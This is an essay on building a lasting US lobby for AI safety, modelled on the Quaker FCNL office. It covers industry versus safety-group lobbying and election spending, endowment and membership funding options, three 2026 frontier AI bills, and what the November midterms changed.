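Congress twice rejected proposals to override state AI laws in 2025, Legis1 notes. Protecting those laws was the best result of the year for supporters of AI regulation. ARI had lobbied on the budget bill that contained one of the proposals, but so had many others, including state officials, so it is unclear how much ARI influenced the outcome. Supporters have found it harder to get new laws passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the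 House floor by mid-September 2026.

### What the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending alone at $5.9 million.

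| Organization | Quarter | Reported spending on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| American Security Fund (one outside firm) | Second, 2026 | $30,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | Second, 2025 | $74,165 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (in-house) | Third, 2024 | $230,000 |
| FCNL (all issues) | Third, 2025 | $1 million |
| Meta (all issues) | Third, 2026 | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia (all issues) | Third, 2026 | $7.5 million |

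The figures come from different quarters, and FCNL's includes most of its running costs. The safety groups have probably grown since they filed theirs. Even so, an office with a $4 million budget would spend less in a year than Meta spends on lobbying in three months.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That total includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, so it covers lobbyists for safety groups as well as for their opponents.

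Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spend money on elections. AI companies and their executives gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), but Anthropic's share went largely to candidates who favour regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) finds that AI-focused political committees spent $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side of safety groups and populist critics of the companies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is wrong about elections but closer to the truth about lobbying, though some of the companies that lobby also want more oversight.

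### Income without a stake in AI

AI safety can raise money, but much of it comes from people who have grown rich from AI. According to Longterm Wiki, ARI refuses corporate donations and is funded mainly by the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving. But Carson also heads Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI regulation (CNBC, 2026). It had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Gage puts Anthropic's total by November at $40 million.

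Opponents have noticed these funding links, which *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) investigated for the Washington Examiner. A funding link doesn't prove that a company decides what a group says. In October, AI safety advocates widely criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the leading House bill and arguably worse than no new law. The advocates' criticism suggests that they still have some independence. They need it because a company that wants regulation in general may not want the version they think is necessary.

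Even donors who don't work for an AI company may own part of one. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's largest donors, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving's main funder. Chen also asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter cited an estimated 10 percent chance of this, but would have guessed higher.

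Another comment was that funding might matter less in such a world, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. For a permanent lobby, funding could matter more. After a crash, legislators would lose interest and the companies would say that regulation was holding back the recovery, so the office would be most useful when its donors had the least to give. FCNL went through a mild version of this in 2009.

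### An endowment of $80 million or $100 million

Suppose the office costs $4 million a year, about what FCNL's 501(c)(4) spends. To cover this from an endowment, it would need $80 million if it withdrew 5 percent a year, or $100 million at a more cautious 4 percent. FCNL's endowment provides only about half a million dollars a year, an eighth of that budget, so FCNL has to raise most of its money every year.

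The extra $20 million protects against inflation. If the investments return 4 percent a year after inflation, an office that withdraws 4 percent a year can stay the same size indefinitely, while one that withdraws 5 percent would have to shrink by about a fifth over twenty years.

The endowment's investments matter just as much. Each year, FCNL withdraws 5 percent of its endowment's three-year average value, which softens the effect of a bad year. If an $80 million fund held only AI shares and they fell by 80 percent, the same rule would allow $2.9 million in the first year but only $800,000 by the third. An ordinary US index fund would be safer, but Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta are among its largest holdings, so an office that wanted no stake in AI would have to pay for a fund that excluded them.

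An $80 million endowment would be enormous for a Quaker lobby, which hopes to raise $20 million in five years. In AI politics, Public First Action had raised $80 million by June, largely to spend on one election, so a few donors could quickly endow an AI safety office if they wanted to.

Donors might also end up taking the place of the office's members. This is a serious risk, because a handful of donors could push the office to follow their own views on AI, or close it when they lost interest. An endowment reduces the risk, since donors lose most of their leverage once they have given the money. FCNL depends on a few dozen large donors for its long-term funds, but a committee of Quakers sets its positions. An AI office could likewise give its donors no vote on policy.

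The office could also cover its $4 million budget with small gifts, if 40,000 members gave $100 a year each. FCNL's email list has 140,000 addresses and AI worries many people, so 40,000 paying members is ambitious but not absurd.

### Members and a moral mandate

*Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters did call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, and people oppose data centres for reasons such as electricity bills and water use. A voter who opposes a local data centre may have no opinion on how the government should test a new model.

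Some groups are trying to organize the people who do have an opinion. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that these grassroots groups have had much less money than the rest of the field. Gates founded one of them, Humans in Control, and so has an interest in saying this. But the imbalance is plausible, because donors who made their money in technology are used to paying for research, and a research grant is easier to judge than a local meeting.

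A church also supports a lobby in ways that a mailing list can't. Quakers keep meeting when Congress is doing nothing about war, and they teach their children why the issue matters. Some leave FCNL money in their wills. Supporters of AI safety tend to be young, so an AI safety lobby would probably wait decades for its first large bequests.

An AI safety lobby would also need a principle that its members could hold for a long time. Quakers oppose war whether or not the next one seems likely. Many people support AI safety because they expect a catastrophe, and they might leave if ten years passed without one. A principle such as "nobody should build a machine that people can't control" would last longer than a forecast, because members could believe it without agreeing on the odds of disaster. They would still argue about which machines people can control.

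No church has a teaching on AI comparable to the Quakers' refusal of war, which dates from 1660, and FCNL adopted its AI policy only in 2025. But Quakers had no teaching on nuclear testing in 1945 either, and they applied their refusal of war to the new weapon. They can do the same with autonomous weapons. Pacifism gives no clear answer, however, on whether a company may train a more powerful chatbot. Churches would probably unite quickly on keeping people responsible for decisions to kill, and more slowly, if at all, on licensing commercial models.

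### Expertise, allies and patience

AI safety groups are better placed on technical questions than the churches were. ARI's advisory board, for example, includes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. But the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them, and often own shares in them. An office could hire former employees and require them to sell their shares, though this would rule out some candidates. It could also ask academics to check its technical claims, as test ban supporters in Congress did with the retired weapons scientist Ray Kidder.

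An AI safety lobby could easily find allies. The groups behind the September letter and the Pro-Human declaration range from the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America to the Institute for Family Studies. Such breadth helped the Iraq repeal, but everyone in that coalition wanted to repeal the same short law. AI's critics want many things, including safer chatbots for children, protection for jobs, fewer data centres and a halt to superintelligence. A legislator could please most of them without doing anything about superintelligence.

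The most obvious thing AI safety lacks is patience. Most of the groups are only a few years old, and political money can disappear quickly. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the industry's main political committee, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Donations to safety groups could also stop after an election goes badly for them.

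### Three ways to build the office

The quickest option would be for FCNL to take on civilian AI. It already has a building, trained volunteers and long relationships with congressional staff. Two lobbyists and an assistant might cost $500,000 a year with overheads (a rough guess), which a $10 million endowment could cover by paying out 5 percent a year. But that gift would nearly double FCNL's endowment and give AI donors a large presence in a Quaker institution. FCNL also revises its priorities only every two years. Unless Friends chose civilian AI this November, the next regular opportunity is probably in late 2028. The 2025 policy may let lobbyists do some work on it before then, but they would have to fit it in among many other issues. Republicans who disagree with FCNL about the military budget might also not want its advice on AI.

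Alternatively, several denominations could pay for a joint office, as several Mennonite bodies did in 1968. Ten churches giving $400,000 a year each could cover the $4 million. Catholics and evangelicals would bring many more voters than Quakers can, and better access to Republicans, as they did for New START. But several likely partners are shrinking, and $400,000 a year is a lot to ask of a church that is closing congregations. The partners would also have to agree on what to say. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a secular body with more than 50 member organizations, illustrates the problem. Its plans include public policy, the design of AI systems, work with foreign governments and influence over markets, which is far too much for a small lobby.

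In the third design, a secular membership organization would copy FCNL's structure, with local groups that discuss priorities and a national committee that decides without voting. The physicist Leo Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962, and it still lobbies on nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that such an office doesn't need a church to survive. But the Council's founders didn't have to build FCNL's system of local discernment, which would probably take years to work well among people without shared habits of worship. Until then, the staff and the largest donors would make most of the decisions.

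The third design fits the definition best, because its members would have joined to work on AI. The first could start much sooner, and FCNL could lobby on a few AI bills while a new organization recruited members. Denominations would probably help more by signing letters and visiting senators as allies than by running another office.

### Whether AI leaves time for patience

FCNL worked against the Iraq authorizations for more than a decade before Congress repealed the 2002 law. A lobby for AI safety may not have that long. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would become 32 times as long in 18 months. Gates thinks there is probably little time to slow AI down and that new money would be useful within "weeks, not months", but also says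 that grassroots work takes time. If both points are right, a membership organization founded today could be ready too late.

AI companies also move faster than weapons programmes and need less from Congress. The Air Force had to ask Congress for B-1 money every year, which gave opponents regular chances to stop it. A company with private investors can train and release a model without asking Congress for anything. FCNL has done best when it only needed to stop Congress from acting, as with universal military training. On AI, inaction usually helps the companies. The main exception is the attempt to override state laws, which may be why the safety side did well there in 2025.

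The pace of AI is a good argument against saving most of the money for later. If the outcome will be settled within ten years, an office doesn't need to last forever. About $32 million, invested at 4 percent after inflation, would provide $4 million a year for ten years. That is less than half the cost of a permanent endowment, and donors could spend the difference on lobbying now.

The speed of AI development is a weaker argument against having a lasting office at all, since Congress may move slowly even when the technology moves quickly. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the journalist Casey Newton's point that after 2016 Congress debated social media for years and never passed meaningful regulation, leaving the subject mostly to judges and juries. If Congress handles AI the same way, the groups still lobbying in 2032 will matter. If it does pass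 a law, someone will have to monitor the regulator's rulemaking, defend the regulator's budget every year and notice when companies ask for exemptions. A lasting office would be useless only if the decisive events came before any of this, and nobody knows whether they will.

### The frontier AI bills

Congress has moved quickly on AI in 2026 by its own standards. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals after years of limited action. Three bills now cover the most advanced models, known as frontier AI.

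The first was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. Its cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill combined independent audits and incident reporting with uniform national standards, partly to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

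| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

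All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The groups behind the September letter had already asked for stronger state laws to be left in place. They can't yet show that they changed the sponsors' minds, because a summer of AI incidents and an election may also have influenced them.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what people worried about superintelligence want. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models grow in capability and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. A lobbyist with good access to the sponsors could usefully spend the winter trying to shorten that delay.

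None of the three bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### What the midterms changed

In November the Democrats won both houses. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators they would need only four Republicans to end a filibuster. Hashim expects a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing to pass in the first few months of 2027, and thinks President Trump might sign it.

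If Trump vetoed it instead, 56 Democratic senators would need 11 Republicans to override him, and 261 House Democrats would need 29. So far only one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has put her name to the SAFE AI Act.

Safety groups tried to build support in both parties, but the election left them with much more support among Democrats. According to Gage, the Democrats backed by Public First Action's network won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups, which Gage calls populist, opposed a total of ten candidates, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so it's hard to tell how much the groups' spending mattered. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's committee says it will be back in 2028, and the safety groups won't necessarily have the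 same influence then.

An existing office could approach the Republicans who remain, beginning with those whose constituents are worried about AI. It could also work with the executive branch, which sometimes acts much faster than Congress. At the start of December, for example, the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. ARI and the other existing groups can do this work in January, and so could FCNL if Friends agreed, but a new membership organization would still be looking for staff.
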